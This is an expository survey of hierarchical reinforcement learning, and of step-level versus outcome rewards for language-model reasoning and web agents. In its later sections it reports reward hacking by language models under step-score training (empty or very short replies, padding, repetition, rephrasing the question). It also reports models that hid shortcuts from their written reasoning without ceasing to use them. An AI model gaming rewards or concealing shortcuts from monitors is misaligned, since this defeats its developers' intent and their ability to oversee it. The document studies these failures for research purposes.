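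A second rule, information hiding, keeps each level's problem small. A manager receives the area the learner is in but not the exact square, and a worker receives its current order but not the purpose behind it. A manager also learns from a move only if every level below it carried out its orders, because otherwise it would be evaluating an order that was not followed.

The hierarchical learner was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first because it wasted many moves on impossible or inappropriate orders. It later overtook Q-learning, and did so sooner in more complex mazes. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the hierarchical learner took a while to stop searching the old spot, but its lower levels had already learned to navigate the maze, so it could explore efficiently after that. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learners, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

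The worker must learn to carry out every possible order, including those that don't help with the current goal. Dayan and Hinton therefore expected the method to be more useful when the task can change. The fixed division into areas also caused some mistakes. In a smaller maze, for example, the learner went north from one square near the barrier when south was better.

### Actions that last many steps

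To the manager, an order is like a single action that takes many steps. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) built a general theory of such actions, which they called options. An option consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open.

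Q-learning needs only a small change to work with options. When option $o$ starts in state $s$ and ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$, the learner updates its estimate by

$$Q(s, o) \leftarrow Q(s, o) + \alpha \Big( r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s', o') - Q(s, o) \Big)$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected on the way and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The value of the final state thus travels back $k$ steps in one update. Suppose that the only reward is 40 steps away. Ordinary Q-learning moves value back one step per attempt, so it needs 40 successful attempts before the starting state has any value. With options that last 10 steps each, it needs four. The reward still counts for only $\gamma^{40}$ at the start, so options make value spread faster without changing how much a distant reward is worth.

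Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. They supplied options that led from anywhere in a room to one of its two doorways, then calculated the value of each square by working backwards from a goal in one doorway. Accurate values spread only one square per round of calculation with single steps, but reached the neighbouring rooms in one round and the whole grid in two with the doorway options.

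These options were defined in advance. A worker that has to learn its own options needs a reward for each one, and someone has to choose those rewards.

### Montezuma's Revenge with hand-picked subgoals

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, became a well-known test for hierarchical learners. The player guides an explorer through rooms full of deadly traps to collect treasure. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down several ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key worth 100 points, then reach and open a door for another 300. The game gives no reward before the key, and DQN, a program that had learned many other Atari games, scored 0.

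Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced h-DQN, which played *Montezuma's Revenge* with two networks, a manager and a worker. They built a detector that picked out objects on the screen, such as ladders, doors and the key. The manager chose one of these objects, and the worker earned a reward if the explorer reached it. The manager's reward was the game score.

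For about the first 2.3 million steps, the manager chose objects at random while the worker learned to reach some of them. Then both networks trained together for another 2 million steps. By the end, the agent was getting the key and opening the door, scoring about 400 points per game.

In one game, the agent succeeded by going to the bottom-right ladder, then the key, then the top-right door. A manager choosing at random among six objects, with a worker that could reach them all, would pick these three in the right order about once in 216 tries. A player pressing buttons at random would have to get a far longer sequence right.

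Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the idea on a row of six states. The learner starts in the second state, and when it tries to move right, it moves left half the time. The episode ends at the leftmost state, where the learner earns 1 if it has already visited the rightmost state and 0.01 if it hasn't. Ordinary Q-learning went straight to the leftmost state for 0.01. A hierarchical learner that could choose any state as a subgoal averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even a learner that always tries to move right reaches the rightmost state only one time in five.

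The objects in Montezuma's Revenge served as milestones, like the items in Minecraft, except that the manager had to learn their order. People still had to decide which kinds of things could be subgoals. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that to finish the whole game, the system would also need a way to discover objects by itself, a memory, and the ability to abandon a subgoal halfway.

### Subgoals as directions

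Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the manager invent its own subgoals. Their network turns what it has seen into a list of numbers, the state $s_t$. The manager's subgoal $g_t$ is a direction in which these numbers should change over the next ten steps. At each step the worker earns

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(s_t - s_{t-k},\, g_{t-k})$$

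Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the subgoal is to go east and the state moves 3 units east and 4 units north, the similarity is 0.6. The worker therefore gets some reward for moving partly in the right direction, whereas h-DQN's worker got none until it reached the object.

The manager learns by comparing the return with its own prediction. If the return is higher than predicted, training turns the subgoal towards the direction in which the state actually moved, and if it is lower, away from that direction.

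Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed reward hiding by also giving the worker the game's reward. The worker maximizes

$$R_t + \alpha R^I_t$$

where $R_t$ is the return from the game, $R^I_t$ is the return from following the manager, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Workers that earned rewards only from the manager did worse than workers with the mixture. The best weight varied from game to game.

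On Montezuma's Revenge, the manager discounted future rewards by 0.999 per step and the worker by 0.99. A reward 1,000 steps away therefore kept 37% of its value for the manager but almost none for the worker. The system learned to complete the first room in under 200 million steps, then visited several others and scored up to 2,600 points. An ordinary network with a memory took more than 300 million steps to complete the first room, then made no further progress until about 900 million. Two of the subgoals the manager learned roughly matched a ladder and the key, which had been hand-picked as subgoals for h-DQN.

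The hierarchical system had mixed results on other games. It scored seven times as much as its closest rival on Frostbite, but an ordinary network did better on Breakout and Seaquest, where planning far ahead seemed to matter less. The learning curves show only the best five of 100 runs with different settings. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* that the official code was never released and that they found no independent version that reproduced the results.

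### When the worker improves, the manager's experience goes out of date

HIRO, a system for controlling simulated robots, had to solve another problem that arises when both levels learn at once. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a four-legged robot, the ant, which had to get through a maze, push a block out of its way or use one as a bridge. The manager's subgoal $g_t$ is a desired change in the robot's position and posture, and the worker's reward is the remaining distance with a minus sign:

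$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

The subgoals use the robot's own measurements rather than a representation the network still has to learn, so the worker gets useful feedback from the start of training.

HIRO stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly to make the most of limited practice. But the manager's old records become misleading as the worker changes. Suppose that early in training the manager orders the robot to go 2 metres east. The worker, still unskilled, moves it 1 metre north instead, which happens to bring it closer to the target. The record suggests that "go 2 metres east" is a good order here. A few thousand steps later, the worker would follow the same order correctly and take the robot east, away from the target.

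HIRO keeps the record but changes the order in it. It considers ten candidates: the original order, the movement that actually happened, and eight random variations on that movement. It then picks the order $\tilde g$ under which the current worker would act most like the old one, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is an action in the record, and $\mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)$ is the action the current worker would take in the same state under the new order. In the example, the best match is probably "go 1 metre north", so the manager now has an accurate record of what that order does.

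A simpler method always replaces the manager's order with the place the worker reached. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared this method with HIRO's in a U-shaped maze. Both learned faster than a system that left its records unchanged, and HIRO's did better than the simpler one. HIRO learned its tasks from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time.

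### How much of the benefit is exploration

Hierarchy might help the learner find successes or work out what caused them. Nachum, Tang and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), using four tasks with a simulated ant on which hierarchical learners did well and ordinary learners made almost no progress.

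Subgoals can improve exploration because the robot heads for one place over many steps instead of choosing each step at random. If it took 100 steps and chose forwards or backwards at random each time, it would typically end up about 10 steps from where it started. If it kept to each choice for 10 steps, it would typically end up about 32 steps away. Subgoals can also make learning easier, because the manager has fewer decisions to evaluate and each one matters more.

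HIRO's manager normally works in blocks of ten steps, both when it acts and when it learns. Nachum and colleagues varied the block length separately for each. For learning, any block longer than one step worked about equally well. For acting, longer blocks worked better on three of the four tasks, although the system could often make some progress with one-step blocks.

They then trained an ordinary learner on experience that a hierarchical learner had collected. The ordinary learner did about as well as the hierarchical one on every task except the maze, as long as each update used the rewards from three consecutive steps. Such updates move value back several steps at a time, as options do, but need no manager. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the ordinary learner should have struggled even with the hierarchical learner's experience.

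Finally, Nachum and colleagues gave ordinary learners two simpler exploration methods inspired by hierarchy, which made them competitive with the hierarchical learners. They concluded that most of hierarchy's benefit came from exploration. So the worker's frequent rewards helped mainly by getting the robot to places where it could earn the outcome reward. The result may not carry over to other kinds of task, and the study covered only managers that worked in blocks of a fixed length.

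Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, made much more progress in Montezuma's Revenge without a manager that set rewards. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, each with a saved game and a shrunken picture of the screen to identify it. It repeatedly loads a saved game, plays random actions from there and adds any new situations to the archive. It therefore never has to repeat a long, difficult route by luck before exploring further.

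A second stage trains a network to reproduce the best routes from the beginning of the game, without loading saved games. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, and more than 650,000 when the researchers gave it some information about the game. Loading a saved game is easy in a simulator but impossible for a physical robot.

Other systems without a manager also made progress on Montezuma's Revenge. The 2017 survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* mentions impressive results from programs that estimated how familiar each screen was. It also mentions a program that used expert play to beat the first level.

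### Thirty billion steps of NetHack

Researchers still disagree about when a hierarchy is useful. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, argue that a good hierarchy can improve exploration and credit assignment and let a learner reuse skills in new tasks. But finding good subgoals takes experience and computing time, which is worthwhile only if the learner uses those subgoals enough. A hierarchy that does not fit the task can slow learning. They conclude that it is still unclear what makes a hierarchy good, or which problems need one.

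Most hierarchical systems had also trained on millions of steps, while ordinary learners routinely trained on billions. One obstacle was that different parts of a hierarchy are active at different times, which makes it hard to process many games at once. Henaff and colleagues solved this by using a single network for the manager and all its options. Their system, Scalable Option Learning, ran 35 to 580 times as fast as four existing hierarchical programs.

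They trained it for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful attempt often lasts 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Training took about two weeks on one graphics processor. The worker had two options, one rewarded for raising the game score and the other for regaining health. The manager was rewarded only for the score. It chose which option to run and for how long, from 1 to 128 steps.

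Henaff and colleagues compared this system with three others: an ordinary learner rewarded for the score, an ordinary learner rewarded for a weighted sum of score and health, and a hierarchy with no separate health reward. These three ended up with similar scores. The full system did better and was still improving at the end, so in this game neither the extra reward nor the hierarchy was enough by itself.

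The health reward did not help the ordinary learner because fighting lowers health, so the reward discouraged fights that would have raised the score. In the hierarchy, the health reward counts only while the health option is running, and the manager learned to choose that option more often when health was low. The manager gains nothing from collecting this proxy when doing so doesn't raise the score. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent had no such check, because its bonus was part of the total reward it was trained to maximize.

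In a smaller test, the player has 40 steps to collect gold on one side and leave by a staircase on the other. Collecting gold the whole time earns 20 points, and so does leaving immediately. The best plan is to collect 8 pieces of gold and then leave, for 28 points. The manager learned to run the gold option for exactly 16 steps, which leaves just enough time to reach the stairs. The other systems scored lower.

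Henaff and colleagues also found that ordinary learners could largely solve a standard set of simulated mazes if they trained for long enough. They therefore designed a harder maze, where the learner earned rewards for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but first had to move away from it to get round a wall. Their system reached the goal in about 70% of attempts, and the others never did. But the researchers had given it options that were each rewarded for moving in a particular direction, so people had chosen what the worker should learn, as they had with h-DQN's objects.

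### Where subgoals go wrong

A worker can become very good at reaching subgoals that don't help with the task. Reward hiding is designed to allow this, so that the worker can learn before the manager has learned which subgoals are useful. But until the first success, the manager's reward is always zero, which gives it no basis for choosing between subgoals. In Henaff and colleagues' smaller tests, adding two irrelevant options slowed learning, although the system eventually caught up. Adding copies of useful options made little difference.

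Designers can avoid choosing subgoals by training every level on the outcome reward alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues say such a hierarchy tends to collapse in one of two ways. Either one option grows to handle the whole task, or the manager switches options at every step and so controls each action itself. The outcome reward doesn't prevent this, because a policy that chooses one action at a time can earn as much reward as a hierarchical one. Designers therefore often add penalties that favor several long-lasting options, or fix the length of each option, as HIRO does.

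A manager is also limited to the subgoals it can express. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, their doorway options alone could no longer solve the task, because they all ended in doorways. The learner had to be allowed to take single steps as well. In the 2019 ant experiments, subgoals were positions of the robot, so a manager could not directly set moving a block as a subgoal. It had to find a series of positions that would make the robot push the block. Orchestrators built on language models can describe a subgoal like moving a block in words.

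Even a suitable subgoal can fail if the manager has too little information. Suppose a wall divides one area of Dayan and Hinton's maze in two, and only the eastern half has a way south. The manager observes only that the learner is somewhere in the area, so "go south" will seem to succeed or fail at random. Dayan and Hinton warned that missing details like this can make a task impossible to solve, and suggested dividing such areas more finely.

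## Mathematical reasoning: rewarding each step or only the answer

A written solution to a mathematics problem comes in steps, so a designer can reward progress without inventing subgoals. A program can compare the final answer with the known one, and a person or a second model can judge the steps. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether language models learn better from rewards for individual steps or from a reward for the answer alone.

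Step rewards usually come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model instead predicts whether the whole solution has the right answer.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and, among the problems it answered correctly, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning. For example, one model correctly worked out that someone uses 12 face masks every two days, but wrote in its reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day".

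Some models learned by imitating complete human solutions. Others learned from final answers alone, by writing 96 solutions to each problem and training on those that reached the right answer. In the tests, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one:

| Learned from | Solution picked by | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
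| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Imitating human solutions barely improved the answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

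The outcome reward model reduced faulty reasoning almost as much as the process reward model, although it had learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

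### Labels from people and labels from continuations

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected far more human labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a harder set of problems called MATH. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model, because each had to contain a mistake that the model had missed.

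Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the steps. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, but if one step drops to 10%, the score falls to 8%. By picking the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem, they solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, picking from 100 solutions was correct 72.9% of the time with the process reward model, 63.8% with an outcome reward model and 61.3% with a majority vote.

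Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step automatically. For each step, a language model finishes the solution from that point eight times, and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer.

Suppose that pens come in packs of three for £2, and the problem asks for the price of 12 pens and a £5 notebook. The answer is £13. An invented wrong solution might score as follows:

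| Latest step | Continuations that reach £13 | Soft estimate | Hard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pens are 4 packs | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 packs cost 4 × 3 = £12 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| The total is 12 + 5 = £17 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft estimate is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard estimate is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. It therefore counts the mistaken second step as good, because one continuation corrected it. If each continuation has a 10% chance of correcting a mistake, at least one of eight will do so 57% of the time. A sound step can also get a hard estimate of 0. If each continuation from it has a 20% chance of succeeding, all eight will fail 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues nevertheless trained on hard estimates, because these fit easily into ordinary language-model training.

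### Choosing answers and training on the scores

Step scores can help to choose among finished solutions, or they can serve as rewards that change the model itself. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did only the first. Wang and colleagues tried both, with these results on MATH problems:

| Use of the scores | Without a reward model | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from 256 solutions (LLaMA2-70B) | 39.4% (majority vote) | 40.4% | 44.5% |
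| Training reward (Mistral-7B) | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Success at choosing solutions is weak evidence that a reward model's scores will stay reliable in training. The choice is only among solutions the model already tends to write, and most of those resemble the ones the reward model learned from. Training favors whatever raises the score, as with any proxy, so it can expose flaws in the reward model that almost never matter in ordinary solutions.

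### Rewarding progress

By 2024, automatically labelled step rewards had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over outcome reward models. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that these rewards measured the wrong thing. A step can be correct without bringing the answer any closer, as when a model restates the question. The estimated chance of success is also an imperfect reward, because a useless step after a strong start still gets a high score.

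Setlur and colleagues instead reward the change in the chance of success,

$$A^\mu(s, a) = Q^\mu(s, a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the chance that another policy $\mu$, called the prover, will reach the right answer from the solution so far, and $Q^\mu(s, a)$ is the prover's chance after step $a$. In the pen problem, the mistaken second step would earn 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75, and restating the question would earn about 0.

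The prover has to differ from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning already compares each step with what the model would achieve on average from the same point, so measuring progress by the model's own chance of success adds nothing. The prover's results also can't be used to separate good steps from bad if it is so weak that it fails after any step, or so strong that it succeeds after any step.

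One possible prover is the model itself with $K$ attempts, which succeeds if any attempt does. This raises a success rate of $q$ to $1 - (1 - q)^K$. Suppose that a step raises the model's own chance from 10% to 30%:

| Attempts allowed | Chance before the step | Chance after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| 32 | 97% | almost 100% | 3 points |

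When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question. This earned a high reward because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward made two sizes of Google's Gemma model about 7 percentage points more accurate than training with an outcome reward model alone. They matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the training data. The smaller Gemma was the best prover for both sizes, even though the models in training soon surpassed it.

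These rewards look like potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. If training credited each step with all the progress after it, the terms would cancel and leave only the outcome. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step with only its own progress. A good step in a failed solution can then earn a reward, but the method loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

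### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek judged step rewards much less favorably. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with GRPO and rewards based on simple rules. A program checked the final answer or ran tests on the code, and the model earned a further reward for using the right format. The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

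DeepSeek's researchers also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for setting them aside:

- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

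They still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. They added that their failure did not prove the approach could not work.

An attempt to copy AlphaZero's search also failed to produce steady improvement. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and the researchers found it hard to train a network that could judge unfinished solutions.

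Rewarding only the answer also failed with some models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, two smaller models made no meaningful progress on AIME problems and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. R1-Zero started from a much larger model that could already solve some of the problems.

### How models exploit step scores

The way a model exploits step scores often depends on how training combines them. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied the usual method, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. They compared it with a rule that credits every step up to the worst one with the worst score, and later steps with nothing. In this invented solution, the model plans well but then makes a mistake:

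| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, part 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Plan, part 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plan, part 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Conclusion | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, training encourages the first two planning steps and discourages the calculation. The model would also earn 2.1 instead of 1.3 if it stopped after the plan. In the experiments, models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed almost immediately.

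Models trained with the worst-step rule did about as well as those trained with checked answers, and needed only 30% as many training steps. The best version of one model also used a small share of checked answers. But training could collapse within five updates when the checker wrongly accepted long, repetitive solutions.

Scoring a solution by its worst step can also be exploited, because a solution with almost no content contains few mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on AIME problems using only step scores. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The model avoided errors by writing very little when the reward model used the lowest step score, and wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning when a different reward model used the last step's score. Low accuracy was expected because the problems were very hard for a model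 of that size, but the scores should have been low too.

Other experiments have found similar tricks:

- **Empty replies:** In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model began to give empty or extremely short replies after about 30 rounds of training. In another run, the model put its whole solution into one long step.
- **Padding:** Part of the reward in *ScalePRM* (2025) was the average step score, and models learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If three of four steps are correct, the average is 75%. Splitting each correct step into three raises it to 90% without fixing the mistake.
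- **Repetition:** *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports rewards that rose quickly as the text became repetitive and accuracy fell.

Penalizing written reasoning can also backfire. In October 2026, Google reported that penalizing shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made the model mention them less often, but not necessarily use them less often.

### Step rewards from checked answers

Some newer methods tie step rewards more closely to results that a program can check. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no step labels. According to the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PRIME derives its rewards from outcome labels and the model's own rollouts.

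PRIME trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, and compares it with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token and $\beta$ sets the scale. If the second model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token earns $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. These rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and that total is what PRIME trains to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The scores for single tokens come as a by-product.

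PRIME keeps updating the second model on new solutions, so the model in training has less time to exploit an outdated score. But Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods still depend heavily on checked answers. If the model never solves a certain kind of problem, PRIME has only wrong solutions of that kind to learn from.

### Checking steps with exact programs

In some tasks, a program can check every step. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a small language model on three games, rewarding each move that passed a check. In Sudoku, the program compares each digit with the puzzle's only solution. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it searches ahead for the best move. In Minesweeper, it goes through every arrangement of mines that fits the board and rewards the model for opening a square with the lowest chance of a mine, or for flagging a square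 that must contain one.

The training method is a version of GRPO that compares moves made at the same turn in different rollouts. A group in which every rollout loses can therefore still provide a signal, as long as some moves were better than others. The table shows how often the models finished a game successfully:

| Reward | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.9% | 0.8% |
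| Final result only | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Steps scored by continuations | 34.7% | 2.3% |
| Steps checked by a program | 56.3% | 10.4% |

Scoring steps by their continuations, as Math-Shepherd does, worked less well than rewarding only the final result. More frequent rewards helped only when they were accurate. Yuan and colleagues also report that weaker checkers did much worse, and that the skills learned from exact checks carried over to other reasoning tasks.

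Even an exact check can measure the wrong thing. In Minesweeper, the program rewards the safest next square, which isn't always the one that gives the best chance of finishing the board. Most open-ended tasks have no exact checker, so developers who want to give agents partial credit usually have to rely on rougher measures.

Yuan and colleagues also analyzed a simplified task with $T$ steps, each correct with probability $p$, in which one mistake makes the final result wrong. The average training signal from step checks is proportional to $T$, while the signal from the final result is proportional to $T p^T$. With $p = 0.9$, $T p^T$ is 3.5 for 10 steps, 0.26 for 50 and 0.003 for 100.

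### When final results contain enough information

That calculation applies to one way of learning from results, and a better algorithm might learn more from the same data. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that, when learning from a fixed collection of past attempts, using final results requires at most polynomially more data than using step rewards as tasks get longer.

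Final results can reveal the value of a step if it occurs in enough different attempts. Similarly, a shopper can't work out the price of bread from one receipt that shows only the total, but can from many receipts for different combinations of goods.

The theorem assumes coverage, meaning that the data include the states and actions that the policies under comparison would reach, so it does not address how to find a first success. A polynomial increase in data can also be large. If the increase grew with the square of the task's length, for example, a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as much data.

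The same researchers and Fan Chen then studied a learner that has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns from final results in a number of attempts that grows roughly as

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall from the best policy, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard it is for one set of data to cover everything that different policies might do. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of attempts by eight. The result also assumes that the learner's models can represent the true rewards and values. Unless the environment is deterministic, it further assumes that they can still do so after each round of updating the values.

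But Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem in which every algorithm that learns from final results alone needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$, the number of dimensions in the reward function. Step rewards allow learning in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A learner sets 20 switches in its first step and earns a reward equal to the share it got right. In the second step it loses that reward unless all 20 were right, so its total is either 0 or 1. A learner that sees both rewards can test one switch at a time and find the right setting in about 20 attempts. If it sees only the total, it gets 0 for all but one of over a million possible settings.

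Coverage explains the difference between this example and the positive results. The learner would need data on all million settings, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is enormous and the algorithm's guarantee is useless in practice. Step rewards avoid the problem because each switch adds to the reward separately, so the learner can infer the rewards of the other settings from a few. Mathematics may be closer to the favorable case, since sound steps tend to go with right answers, but nobody has a practical way to measure coverage for long solutions written by a language model.

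### Making problems longer bit by bit

A curriculum can make successes more frequent without step rewards. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained GSM8K problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. The model earned a reward only for the last answer. It trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five.

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Training on single problems alone raised accuracy on two-problem chains to 39.4%, while training on chains of up to two problems raised it to 56.2%.

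Each stage also made the next one easier to learn. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any four-problem chains. If all chains were equally hard, this would reduce the share of groups in which all eight rollouts fail from 57% to 26%. Training only on five-problem chains or on a random mixture of lengths did not improve results on long chains.

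Motwani and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, such a curriculum keeps the data needed from growing exponentially as chains get longer, much as step rewards would. The trained model also improved on competition problems, which nobody had divided into parts. But it still solved only 9.8% of five-problem chains, up from 3.6%.

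## Web navigation and travel planning: partial credit for language-model agents

A program usually can't check every click a language-model agent makes on a shopping site the way it can check every move in Sudoku. Checking whether the agent has reached a milestone, such as logging in or finding the right product, is often easier. Several recent training methods reward agents for reaching such milestones.

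### Subgoals written by a stronger model

MiRA, a method from Google DeepMind, uses a strong model to write milestones for a weaker one. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) tested it on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on sites that include a shop, a map and the software platform GitLab. They first looked at why agents failed and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in nearly half of its attempts, typically repeating the same few actions.

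In MiRA, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals for each task and checks which ones the agent completes. For a request to open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, the subgoals are to log in, go to the to-do page, review the list and open the first item.

Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 21% still failed the task, and 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal. The share of subgoals completed was a better guide to success than whether an attempt completed them all. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had the higher share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

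MiRA turns the subgoals into a progress score that rises steadily from one to the next. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent completes three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6, then spends three more steps on scrolling, checking and exiting. Each subgoal is worth a third of the score. MiRA spreads the last third over steps 5 to 9, so that the closing steps also count as progress:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
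|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1 |

These scores depend on when the agent will complete its next subgoal, so MiRA can calculate them only after a successful attempt. A neural network learns to predict them from the current page and the actions so far. During training, each step then earns a bonus for the change in predicted progress,

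$$\alpha \big( P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t) \big)$$

where $P$ is the network's prediction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

The theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not cover this bonus, although the bonus resembles that kind of shaping. The bonus leaves out the discount factor, the network keeps changing, and a failed attempt keeps credit for the progress it ended with. The last difference creates partial credit, so an attempt that fails after two of the three subgoals keeps about $0.67\alpha$.

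### How much the milestones contributed

MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open Google model, from 6.4% to 43.0%. WebRL, the previous best method for open models, had reached 38.4% with a different model. Most of Gemma's improvement came before it earned any rewards, when it learned to imitate demonstrations:

| Training of Gemma3-12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitation | 30.9% |
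| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA without the progress bonus | about 35% |
| Imitation, then full MiRA | 43.0% |

Imitation therefore accounts for about 25 points of the 37-point rise, reinforcement learning without milestones for about 4, and the progress bonus for about 8, or 13 of the 165 tasks. The score without the bonus is an average of three trials, so the gap is less likely to be due to chance, but it might have been different on another set of tasks.

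The bonus also needed a suitable learning rule. When the researchers kept the bonus but switched to a rule that could only make recorded actions more likely, success ended at about 33%, slightly worse than with no bonus.

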